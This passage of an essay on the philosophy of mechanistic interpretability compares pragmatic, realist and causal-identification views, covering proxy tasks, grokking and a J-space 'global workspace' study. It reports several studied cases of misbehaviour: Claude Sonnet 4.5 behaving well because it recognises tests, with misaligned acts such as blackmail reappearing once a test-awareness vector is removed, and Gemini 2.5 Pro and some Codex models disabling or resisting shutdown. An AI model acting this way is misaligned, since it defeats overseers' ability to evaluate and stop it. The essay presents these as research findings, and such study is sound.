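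Researchers can't ask every question about a real network, so they sample some and estimate the best explanation from the results. Méloux and colleagues want them to report the uncertainty as well, either as a confidence set or as a probability distribution over explanations, just as we expect a margin of error from a clinical trial. More data will reduce the sampling uncertainty, but if several explanations fit equally well, the probability stays spread across them. Researchers can break such ties by asking a wider range of questions, which takes more interventions, or by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, which may leave only poor ones. Méloux and colleagues also recommend explanations that people can follow, since experiments suggest that we can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts.

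Under this proposal, a network has no single correct explanation, because the right kind of explanation depends on what somebody wants to know. Researchers must also give up some common causal claims. They can measure a component's average effect on the output, but if other routes through the network would produce the same behaviour, the data don't show that the mechanism is located in that component. Much of the objectivity remains, because once researchers have fixed the questions, the admissible explanations and the measure of error, the best surrogate depends on facts about the network, and they can be wrong about which one it is. The proposal doesn't provide a way to choose the questions.

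### Google DeepMind's turn to measurable tasks

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind reached a similar view by a more practical route. In late 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team wants the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, to go well. It recommends that researchers choose a concrete step towards that goal, which it calls a "North Star", and then a "proxy task" they can attempt on current models to measure their progress. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would convince researchers that they were closer to the North Star. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including ones that ignore the network's internals.

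The team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. It had spent much of 2024 on them, and judged them largely by how closely they reproduced the original activations with a given number of features. It could improve this score but couldn't say what an improvement meant. It learned more by trying them on tasks. For instance, it had expected probes built from these supposedly interpretable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't. But the autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows any facts about a given person or thing.

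The post's main success story comes from Anthropic. When its researchers ran their existing tests on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model was behaving well because it had become better at recognising tests. The researchers took a direction in activation space that seemed to represent this awareness, known as a steering vector, and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate then rose to about 8%. They had computed the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. They did this with what the DeepMind team calls a highly incomplete understanding of the model.

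Another investigation explained a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that the behaviour came from confusion about which instruction took priority. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

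In the post, the team considers the charge that this amounts to giving up, and admits that "in a strictly technical sense" it does. But the team goes further than a constructive empiricist would. It still wants hypotheses about what happens inside a model, provided they predict something that people can check without using the vocabulary of interpretability. If a single direction controls refusal, for example, a model should comply with harmful requests once researchers remove that direction. The team also thinks neural networks contain some legible structure, which accounts for the main patterns in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics, which it is content to leave unexplained. Van Fraassen would take no view on whether this picture is true. The team's pragmatism is mostly a judgement about which research is useful, and it describes reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

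One reader objected in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another answered that nearly all progress comes from modest steps. Within days, Leo Gao, who works on finding simple circuits, published a longer reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that understanding the mechanism helps most when it is hard to tell rival hypotheses apart by outward behaviour alone, such as whether a model is scheming (secretly working against its developers). A commenter on that post argues that humans can't fully understand an AI system, because it absorbs much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it.

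The disagreement continued in 2026. Barez and colleagues say that the choice between the ambitious and pragmatic approaches depends on a project's aims, resources and tolerance for uncertainty. They report that supporters of the ambitious approach think only full understanding can rule out hidden failures, but admit that current tools fall far short of providing it. Pragmatists can point to a complaint by Orgad and colleagues that few findings in the field have led to concrete improvements in performance. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) repeats this complaint.

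### When will the success continue?

A method can succeed on a proxy task and fail on the real goal. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy is informative only if the method has picked out structure in the network that also matters elsewhere. If several internal explanations would account for the success, and some of them would fail on the real goal, we can't tell from the proxy which one we have. Their examples include edits to a model that stop working when someone rewords the prompt, and steering vectors that become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. The shutdown result didn't carry over completely either. According to the DeepMind post, other researchers found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

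Knowing the mechanism was meant to let us predict such failures, just as the weights of the two XOR networks let us predict that their outputs will differ at (0.5, 0.5).

Pragmatists accept that proxies can mislead. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. The team recommends continued testing on different data and replacing any proxy that no longer tracks the goal. In the terms of Méloux and colleagues, researchers who care about reworded prompts should include them in the range of questions and claim nothing outside that range. These precautions are sensible, but they only protect against failures that somebody has thought of. Stanford argues that scientists often fail to imagine rival theories. If he is right, they probably also fail to imagine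 many of the conditions under which a proxy will break down.

A better reply is that mechanistic research hasn't supplied the promised warnings either. Both sides cite the poor performance of sparse-autoencoder probes on unfamiliar data. Joshi and colleagues think the training data didn't constrain the features enough, and that a method with the right guarantees would have made the failure predictable. The DeepMind team takes the failure as a reason to invest less in sparse autoencoders. The result doesn't settle the dispute, because an autoencoder that fails may not have found the mechanism. But if only the real mechanism would have generalised, defenders of mechanistic explanation need a way to recognise it before the failure. Usually that means more tests on a limited set of inputs, and Hume's argument applies to the claim "this unit always computes AND" just as it does to "this probe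 always works". The exception is a claim that someone can calculate from the weights, as with the XOR networks.

This reply seems right about probes, but it works less well for Sonnet 4.5. If a model behaves well because it recognises tests, adding more tests of the same kind won't show how it behaves elsewhere. The researchers got round this with an intervention, but their interpretation of the 8% figure is correct only if the vector they subtracted represented awareness of being tested. The DeepMind team thinks it possible but unlikely that the vector also contained something related to misalignment, so that the intervention caused the bad behaviour it seemed to uncover. It also reports that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail, one of the behaviours that had emerged. The results therefore point to different conclusions about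 how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. To choose between them, researchers need to know what each vector changes inside the model. That is a question about mechanism, even if a pragmatist can investigate it with further predictions and interventions, without reverse-engineering the whole network.

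## The view that internal mechanisms can be known

Realists about mechanisms think researchers can find out what a steering vector changes inside a model and, more generally, which parts of a network produce a behaviour and how. They think there is a fact about how the network works and that the right experiments can establish it, even though a rough surrogate can also be useful.

### Parts, activities and causes

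Much of this position comes from philosophers of biology. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, describes a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one neuron signals to another, for example, small sacs in the first release a chemical, which crosses a gap and binds to receptors on the second. Listing the sacs and receptors without saying what they do doesn't describe the mechanism, and an account that leaves out a step is only what the paper calls a sketch.

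Hume would point out that mechanistic descriptions end in principles nobody can explain. Machamer, Darden and Craver accept this, saying that descriptions "bottom out" in whatever a field takes as basic, so a neurobiologist needn't explain why opposite charges attract. For a neural network, multiplication and addition are a natural place to stop.

The realist also needs an account of causes that goes beyond one event regularly following another. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward proposes that, roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where the intervention affects Y only through X. A falling barometer regularly precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down won't cause one. The relation need only hold under some range of interventions, and people needn't be able to carry them out. The Moon causes the tides, for example, although we can't move it. Pragmatists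 can accept all of this, since it concerns only what would change if something else did. Realists add that the causes researchers find this way can be the working parts of a mechanism.

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposes mutual manipulability as the test for whether something is a working part of a system. The candidate must be inside the system, changing it must change the system's behaviour, and changing the behaviour must change what the candidate does. Neuroscientists test the second condition by stimulating or silencing a brain region, and the third by giving someone a task and observing which regions respond.

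We can try this test on the XOR networks. The idle AND unit in the enlarged difference network fails because it responds to the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The "*a* AND NOT *b*" unit passes in both directions. The constant −1 in the sum network passes in only one direction, because changing it to 0 changes the output for (1, 0) from 1 to −1, but no input changes the constant. Craver uses this asymmetry to distinguish the parts of a mechanism from background conditions, such as the beating heart a person needs to do a crossword. Calling the constant a background condition seems wrong, because it makes the unit compute AND rather than OR. It may be best to apply the test to activations and treat weights and constants as part of the mechanism's organisation.

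Critics such as Michael Baumgartner object more generally that a system's behaviour consists of what its parts do, so nobody can change the behaviour first and then see whether the parts change. Changing the input changes both, so it isn't a clean intervention in Woodward's sense. The two kinds of experiment are still good evidence that a part is involved, even if they don't define what being a part is.

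### From control and success to truth

Ian Hacking argued in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that experimenters have better grounds for realism than theorists do. He had heard about physicists who were looking for quarks by measuring the charge on a tiny niobium ball. To alter the charge, they sprayed the ball with electrons or their positive counterparts, positrons. He concluded, "If you can spray them then they are real." He didn't mean that any particular theory of the electron is true, since physicists may disagree about what electrons are and still use them to investigate something else.

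People can also manipulate a thing successfully while badly misdescribing it. Eighteenth-century experimenters stored electricity in jars and gave each other shocks with it, but they wrongly took it to be a fluid. This objection matters more than usual for neural networks. Nobody doubts that a direction in activation space exists, because it is a list of numbers that a researcher wrote down, and subtracting it from a model's activations shows that it has effects. But Hacking's argument doesn't settle whether the direction represents awareness of being tested.

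A more ambitious argument starts from the success of theories. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. The argument is most persuasive when a theory predicts something nobody expected. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light to a prize competition in Paris. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, worked out that the theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow, which he considered absurd. Another judge had the experiment done, and the spot was there.

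Yet Fresnel thought of light as waves in an ether that filled all space, and physicists have since given up the ether. Larry Laudan argued from cases like this in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) that a theory's success is poor evidence that it is true. His list of successful theories with false central claims also includes the caloric theory, in which heat is a fluid. Realists usually reply that we should believe only the parts of a theory that produced its success. John Worrall observed in 1989 that Fresnel's equations survived even though the ether didn't, and proposed that we learn the structure of things and not their nature. But Fresnel himself would probably have counted the ether among the indispensable parts of his theory.

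In 2004, P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender raised a statistical difficulty for the no-miracles argument. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidate theories are true, and that all the true theories succeed, along with 5% of the false ones. About 60 theories then succeed, of which 10 are true. Success raises the chance that a theory is true from 1% to about 17%, but most successful theories are still false. The argument therefore needs either a short list of candidates or tests that false theories rarely pass. A search for circuits among thousands of units starts with a very long list, so a realist about networks has to rely on severe tests.

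### Why networks look like a favourable case

Researchers have unusually good means of testing explanations of a neural network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare an interpretability researcher to a physicist who knows the fundamental particles and forces perfectly and can move each atom at will. Networks also suit Woodward's account. If a researcher sets one activation by hand, the others in that layer keep their values, so any change in the output must have come through the altered unit. It takes great effort to even approach this degree of isolation in a brain or an economy.

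Being able to read and change every part of a network doesn't guarantee that there is anything intelligible to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks that generalise do contain something intelligible, a claim they call the Explanatory View Hypothesis. A network generalises if it does well on data it hasn't seen, and to do this it must have picked up some of the many regularities in the world its training data come from. A regularity allows a shorter description, as when an equation and a starting position replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the network's internal computations are an implicit explanation of how it reaches its answers. They call an idealised statement of those computations the network's "ur-explanation", and argue that it is unique. Researchers' own explanations are right to the extent that they match it, layer by layer,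 over a stated range of data.

The argument seems strongest for networks that learned a simple rule. It shows that the data have a compact description, but a network could do well on them with thousands of small rules of thumb. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that some networks memorise answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". Their argument also assumes that people can understand the algorithms networks learn, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and present as a conjecture. Méloux and colleagues' many incompatible explanations of small XOR networks are hard to reconcile with the claim of uniqueness.

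Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic interpretability.

- It must be model-level, which means that it concerns the network itself and not a larger system that includes prompts, tools or written reasoning. The DeepMind team's explanation of why Gemini disabled a shutdown script came from its written reasoning, so it doesn't qualify.
- It must be ontic, which means that it refers to things that are really there and not to convenient fictions.
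- It must be causal-mechanistic, tracing a continuous chain from cause to effect. A correlation, a general law or a statement of what something is for won't do.
- It must be falsifiable.

The ontic condition makes realism part of the definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that non-realists may only be able to offer "epistemic" explanations, which help someone understand or predict without claiming to describe what is there. A constructive empiricist could run the same experiments and report the same numbers, but would be doing something else under this definition. So the definition describes what realists aim for, but gives no reason to think they achieve it.

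They also adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, and the network must use that information. The activations must also be able to misrepresent, so that patching in the wrong ones makes the network treat an input as having a property it lacks. Under these criteria, an experiment can show that a realist is wrong about what a direction represents.

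Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a more practical argument. They object that most research on explaining AI follows a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, using each method to answer a narrow question for a particular user. One method highlights the parts of an input that most influenced a decision, and another identifies what an applicant would have to change to get a loan. They argue that we can't learn how the whole system works, or what it will do in unfamiliar conditions, by collecting such answers. They recommend studying complex networks the way biologists study organisms. Biologists break a capacity down into simpler functions, look for the part that performs each one, interfere with those parts, and put the pieces back together to see whether they account for the whole. They repeat this process many times, across many laboratories.

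Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as important to the result doesn't explain why it mattered. Researchers who studied the network's units found some that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and predict. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed it. That is plausible, though anyone who thought of labelling an apple could have found the mistake quickly, and knowing the mechanism gives researchers a reason to try that test. They concede that this kind of research takes more time and labour than developing single methods.

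### How a small transformer adds

The best-known realist success is the explanation of a small network that adds with a Fourier method. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported that small networks sometimes memorise their training examples and then, long afterwards, suddenly become able to answer new ones. They called this grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) investigated what such a network had learned.

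They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. It had one attention layer, which combines information about the two numbers, followed by a layer of 512 ReLU units, and it produced a score for each possible answer. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but nearly all the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the others right too.

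Nanda and colleagues found that the network turned numbers into angles. The method is easier to follow with a smaller modulus, such as 5, where 3 + 4 leaves a remainder of 2. Each number is represented by that many multiples of 72°, a fifth of a full turn, so 3 becomes 216° and 4 becomes 288°. These add up to 504°, which is the same position on the circle as 144°, the angle for 2, because a full turn returns to where it started.

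The network doesn't hold angles, though, but their cosines and sines, and it combines them with two identities from school trigonometry. Here *w* is the angle for the number 1:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For 3 and 4, the first gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95), or about −0.81, and the second gives about 0.59. These are the cosine and sine of 144°. The network then scores each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct. Here, the answers 0 to 4 score −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81.

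With a modulus of 113, one step at the lowest frequency is only about 3°, so an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network instead combines five higher frequencies, whose steps are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. The correct answer scores 1 at every frequency. If the five count equally, its total is 5, and the total for an answer that is off by one is about −2.

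Nanda and colleagues give four lines of evidence for this. They first noticed that activations throughout the network rise and fall regularly as the input numbers increase. When they broke the network's initial encoding of the numbers into waves, only six frequencies had appreciable size, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five.

They then examined the weights that lead from the 512 units to the scores. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, reproduced these weights with an error below 0.55%. If the explanation is right, the activations along those directions should follow the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*), and these functions accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance. The researchers also found that 433 of the 512 units closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

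Finally, they altered the network. The loss measures error, and giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

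These tests are severe. A false explanation is very unlikely to have picked out ten directions in a 512-dimensional space whose removal leaves the network worse than guessing, while removing everything else improves it. But the four lines of evidence are less independent than they seem, because they all depend on describing the network in terms of waves. The improvements also mean that the network performs the cleaned-up algorithm along with something else that slightly interferes with it, and 79 units didn't meet the researchers' standard for a good fit. The abstract's phrase "fully reverse engineer" is therefore a little strong.

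The explanation also helped the researchers understand training. They measured how much the network's performance depended on the five frequencies in earlier versions of the network. This dependence began to grow after about 1,400 passes through the data, and the algorithm was in place by about 9,400, before the network suddenly improved on new examples. That improvement came as the network lost what it had memorised. Realists can fairly count this as a success on a problem the explanation wasn't built for, although Nanda and colleagues couldn't predict when the change would happen.

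Multiplication was a harder case. Earlier researchers found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong choice of waves. Modulo 5, every number except 0 is a power of 2: 2 is 2¹, 4 is 2², 3 is 2³ and 1 is 2⁴. To multiply 3 by 3, we can add the exponents to get 6, then subtract 4 because the powers repeat every four steps. The answer is 2², or 4. Described with waves over these exponents, the network's encoding uses only a few frequencies, and multiplication becomes addition. This encourages realists, since the orderly mechanism existed before anyone had the right description of it. But it also shows how easily researchers can mistake an effect of their description for a property of the network.

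Nobody has done anything this thorough for a large language model. Nanda and colleagues wrote that the analysis took much manual effort and that their measures were specific to this task. Nanda's team at DeepMind later gave up the aim of a complete analysis. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that even for addition, other training settings can produce different mechanisms.

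### A "global workspace" in Claude

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which reports a mechanism in models that people use. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. The title refers to a theory of consciousness first proposed by Bernard Baars. According to this theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that mostly run without our awareness, and we become conscious of something when it enters a workspace that all of these processes can draw on.

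The researchers wanted to find which internal states the model could put into words. At each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would alter the final layer, at the current word and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This average gives a direction in activation space for every word in the model's vocabulary. Pushing an activation in that direction makes the model more likely to say the word, now or later. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the table of derivatives it uses. Applied to a particular activation, it produces a ranked list of words. An activation's J-space component is the part that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can account for. This component never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in activations.

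When Sonnet processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" ranked highly in the middle layers, though it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured the activation's strength along the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two values, leaving the rest unchanged. Sonnet's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

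Swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answer directly, by about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction simply contains some "8", because both swaps should then take effect at the same depth. The researchers also tested whether any direction associated with spiders would have worked as well. They made a second set of directions without the lens, from average activations on prompts that implied the same middle step, and split each into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder, which was much larger, changed it on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers held the J-space values fixed.

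An experiment on line lengths comes close to Craver's test, because the researchers changed the internal state by changing the task, and changed the answer by intervening on that state. Sonnet read short passages with lines of roughly equal length. When it had to continue a passage, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and in one example the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

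A word's high rank in the lens isn't enough to show that the model is using it. When Sonnet read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" ranked highly whatever the task. When the researchers swapped it for "French", Sonnet said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. For that task, the "Spanish" direction was readable but had no effect, like the idle AND unit. The researchers also removed the ten most active directions at every position over a range of layers. Sonnet could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but in the most extensive version of the test it got almost none of the multi-step questions right.

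These causal findings do not depend on the idea of a global workspace. Calling the J-space a workspace adds the claim that it is a small common store which many parts of the model read from and write to. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" gave the right new capital, language and continent, which suggests that different processes read the same direction. Across a wider set of facts, though, only 76 of 192 such swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. Gurnee and colleagues also picked out the 1% of attention components in the middle layers that seemed best suited to copying these directions between words. With those components switched off, the model could report a concept planted in its activations 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off random components did not reduce the rate.

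The analogy with the brain is weaker. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that Sonnet has no clearly separate specialised processors competing for entry to the workspace, and no loops within a single pass through its layers, whereas loops are central to the theory of the brain. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Anthropic invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the brain theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues call the result a landmark but list similar differences. The first similarity they list is that the contents of the J-space can be reported, which they say is what it "was built to capture". This similarity therefore can't count as a discovery about the model.

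The name did suggest an experiment that could have failed. In the brain, a stimulus at the edge of perception tends to enter the workspace completely or not at all. The commentary said that the first draft hadn't shown this for Sonnet and proposed testing it with graded stimuli. Gurnee and colleagues later added an analysis in which they fed in blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, the activations switched sharply to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache still say that such all-or-nothing entry "remains to be fully demonstrated". We would also expect a sharp switch from any network that has to settle on one of two readings, so the result supports the comparison only a little.

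Gurnee and colleagues say that they haven't worked out how a concept gets into the J-space. In Machamer, Darden and Craver's terms, they have a sketch of a mechanism, with some parts and activities well supported by interventions and a gap at the start. Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public, so at least part of the sketch isn't specific to Claude. Realists can claim to know that a particular internal state is a causal step between the question about the web-spinning animal and the answer "8". They can't yet describe the whole causal chain, which Nanda and colleagues very nearly could for addition.

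## The view that claims should stop at what the evidence identifies

If several explanations fit the evidence, a researcher can still claim whatever those explanations agree on. Joshi and colleagues defend this position, which they take from causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with when data support conclusions about causes. A realist can treat it as a rule for judging how much of a mechanism she has found so far. A pragmatist can use it to work out when a method's success should carry over to new cases.

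Joshi and colleagues hold that researchers can know only the structure that all equivalent explanations of a network share. They don't assume that a network has one true description, and they compare equivalent explanations to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which give the same points different numbers. Their view is close to Worrall's proposal that science reveals the structure of things but not their nature.

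### What a study is trying to measure

An estimand is the quantity that would answer a researcher's question if she could compute it exactly. "How accurately can a probe decode refusal from layer 12?" and "How much does the refusal rate change if we alter layer 12?" have different estimands, although a paper might report either result as "layer 12 encodes refusal". To answer the second question, she must also specify an intervention class, the set of changes to the network whose effects she is asking about. An equivalence class is the set of hypotheses she can't distinguish with her evidence. The evidence identifies an estimand if every hypothesis in the class implies the same value for it.

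The sum network from the XOR example has three candidate explanations, the not-both, one-alone and counting algorithms. All three predict the same four outputs, so they form one equivalence class for someone who sees only outputs. Suppose we want to know whether any step of the network's algorithm treats (0, 1) differently from (1, 0). Only the one-alone algorithm has such a step, so the outputs don't identify the answer. Reading the middle layer rules out that algorithm. The two that remain, not-both and counting, treat the inputs alike at every step, so we can conclude that the network's algorithm does too, without knowing which of them is right.

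The class therefore depends on what a researcher can do to the network. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The two look and weigh the same, but someone with a magnet can tell them apart.

Assumptions can shrink the class too. In earlier work, some of the same researchers trained a kind of sparse autoencoder on pairs of texts that differed in an unknown number of concepts. They proved that if the differences are varied enough, the method recovers the concepts that changed, apart from their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method will not separate them, and more data of the same kind won't help. The theorem also does not show whether the network uses the concepts. Testing that requires an intervention.

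How small the class needs to be depends on the task. A simple classifier can use features that the method has blended, as long as the two categories remain separable. Steering requires the group of directions that belongs to a concept, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual directions. Shrinking the class to a single member always requires some choice of vocabulary, because changing the level of detail produces a different interpretation of the same circuit, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

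### Refusal on Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, like rungs of a ladder. The first is association, or whether two things go together. The second is intervention, or what happens if someone changes one of them. The third is counterfactual, or whether a case that has already occurred would have turned out differently if something had been changed. Evidence from one level is not enough on its own to answer questions at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a language model that refuses some requests.

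At the level of association, researchers collect prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, and train a probe to predict the response *y* from the activations *h* at some layer. If the probe succeeds, then p(*y* | *h*) ≠ p(*y*), which means that knowing the activations changes the probability of a refusal. The researchers can then say that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the model represents or computes it there. An earlier layer might detect words about weapons and pass the result along two routes, one to the probed activations and one to the refusal. The probe would then succeed even if the probed activations had no effect on the output.

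At the level of intervention, the researchers replace the activations with a chosen value *h̃* and let the rest of the network run, which Pearl writes as do(*h* := *h̃*). They compare p(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*)) with the ordinary refusal rate p(*y*). If the two differ, changing these activations changes refusal under the conditions they tested, which rules out the story about two routes. This result does not justify calling the activations "the refusal mechanism", because changes elsewhere might work equally well. It also does not justify assuming that the intervention will stop new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

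A change in the refusal rate is also only an average. Refusals could rise from 40 prompts in 100 to 60 because 20 prompts switched from compliance to refusal, or because 40 did and another 20 switched the other way.

The counterfactual question is about one prompt, *x*₀, that jailbroke the model. The researchers have its activations and the harmful answer, and they look for a value *h̃* that would have led to a refusal:

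*y*<sub>*h*←*h̃*</sub>(*x*₀) = refusal

If researchers find a change that would have caused the model to refuse on a particular run, they may claim that effect for that run. To extend the claim to other prompts, they would need a structural model, which is a set of equations for how the relevant variables affect one another.

A true counterfactual may apply to very few cases. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) describes an event that happens only when X and N happen together, where N is much rarer than X. Whenever the event occurs, it would not have occurred without X, so X seems crucial. But N is absent nearly every time X occurs, so X usually makes no difference. Similarly, developers who found the activation behind one jailbreak might learn little about the next. They would learn more from the average effect of an intervention.

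Even evidence at the right level can fail to single out one explanation. If many steering vectors change refusals equally well, the evidence doesn't identify any one of them as the model's refusal variable. Joshi and colleagues call this an identification gap and distinguish it from a mismatch of levels. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) separates the two with a scale of six claims about features. One claim is that a method recovers a particular direction, and another is that changing the direction alters behaviour through the supposed pathway. The most demanding is that the explanation predicts the results of changes it wasn't fitted to.

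### Rerunning the same prompt

Joshi and colleagues write that counterfactual claims about a given prompt remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". But anyone with a network's weights can run the same prompt again with one value changed. That isn't possible for most things people ask counterfactual questions about. For example, a doctor whose patient took a drug and recovered can't go back and withhold the drug.

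Pearl answers counterfactual questions in three steps. The first, abduction, uses what happened to infer the background conditions of the case, such as a patient's general health. The second changes the variable in question. The third works out what would follow if the background conditions stayed the same. For a network, the first step looks trivial. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the input as the only background condition and notes that a fixed input and a fixed intervention determine the result. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) likewise defines the output under an intervention for one given input. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) quotes Pearl's warning that nobody can get from association to intervention "without the causal model", but a network's weights supply a complete causal model of its calculation.

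Joshi and colleagues answer that activation patching performs only the second step. A counterfactual also requires a structural model that specifies which variables stay fixed, and they list the question of when patching a transformer amounts to a real counterfactual as open. They aren't consistent about this. In the refusal example, they let a result for one prompt support a counterfactual claim, and when they classify others' methods, they count patching on a particular prompt as counterfactual evidence.

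The objection seems right about the network's own numbers. Rerunning the model with unit 300 set to zero shows exactly what score it would have given the word "Sorry" on this prompt. The rerun may not reveal every cause, because if either of two units is enough to produce a refusal, switching off only one changes nothing. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that tests of this kind systematically miss such causes. This limits what we can conclude from the counterfactual result, but we still know the result itself.

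Their answer is more convincing when the question is about a feature. Suppose we give the sum network the input (1, 1) and ask what the output would have been if OR had been false. We could set the first middle unit to 0 and leave the second at 1, which gives an output of −2, but OR can't be false while AND is true. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) avoids such combinations by changing the input and leaving the network alone. To bring the first unit to 0, we would change the input to (0, 0), which also brings the second unit to 0 and gives an output of 0. Both calculations are exact, but they hold different things fixed, and we can't determine which one was intended by rerunning the network.

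Generated text raises another difficulty, because a language model gives every possible next word a probability and a separate procedure uses those probabilities to pick one at random. Suppose a model refuses a certain prompt half the time, and three quarters of the time after an intervention. If it complied on one occasion without the intervention, it is hard to determine whether it would have refused on that occasion with the intervention in place.

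The answer depends on how the random choice works. One procedure draws a number between 0 and 1 and refuses if the number is below the network's probability of refusal. Since the model complied, the number was at least 0.5, and half of the numbers from 0.5 to 1 are below 0.75, so the chance that it would have refused is 50%. If the procedure instead draws a separate random number for each version of the network, the chance is 75%. A third procedure draws one number and refuses if it is below 0.5 in the original network, or above 0.25 in the altered one, so the model would certainly have refused. All three procedures produce the same refusal rates before and after the intervention, so measuring those rates cannot distinguish them.

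Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* and choose one procedure. They add a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each word's score and take the word with the highest total, which reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. Given a text, they infer random numbers that could have produced it, alter the model and generate again with the same numbers. In our example, this gives 50%. Holding the randomness constant also let them see an intervention's side effects, and they found that interventions aimed at gender altered unrelated text.

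A developer who controls the sampling software can save its random numbers, or make it always pick the most probable word, so this difficulty mainly affects people who have only the finished text. The difficulty about new prompts is harder to remove. The version of Joshi and colleagues' abstract on the ICML website describes counterfactuals as "predictions of behaviour on unseen examples". Rerunning an old prompt can't check such predictions, though Pearl usually means something else by counterfactuals. "Largely unverifiable" is therefore too strong for claims about recorded activations, but reasonable for most of what researchers want to say about features.

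### How often papers claim more than their evidence

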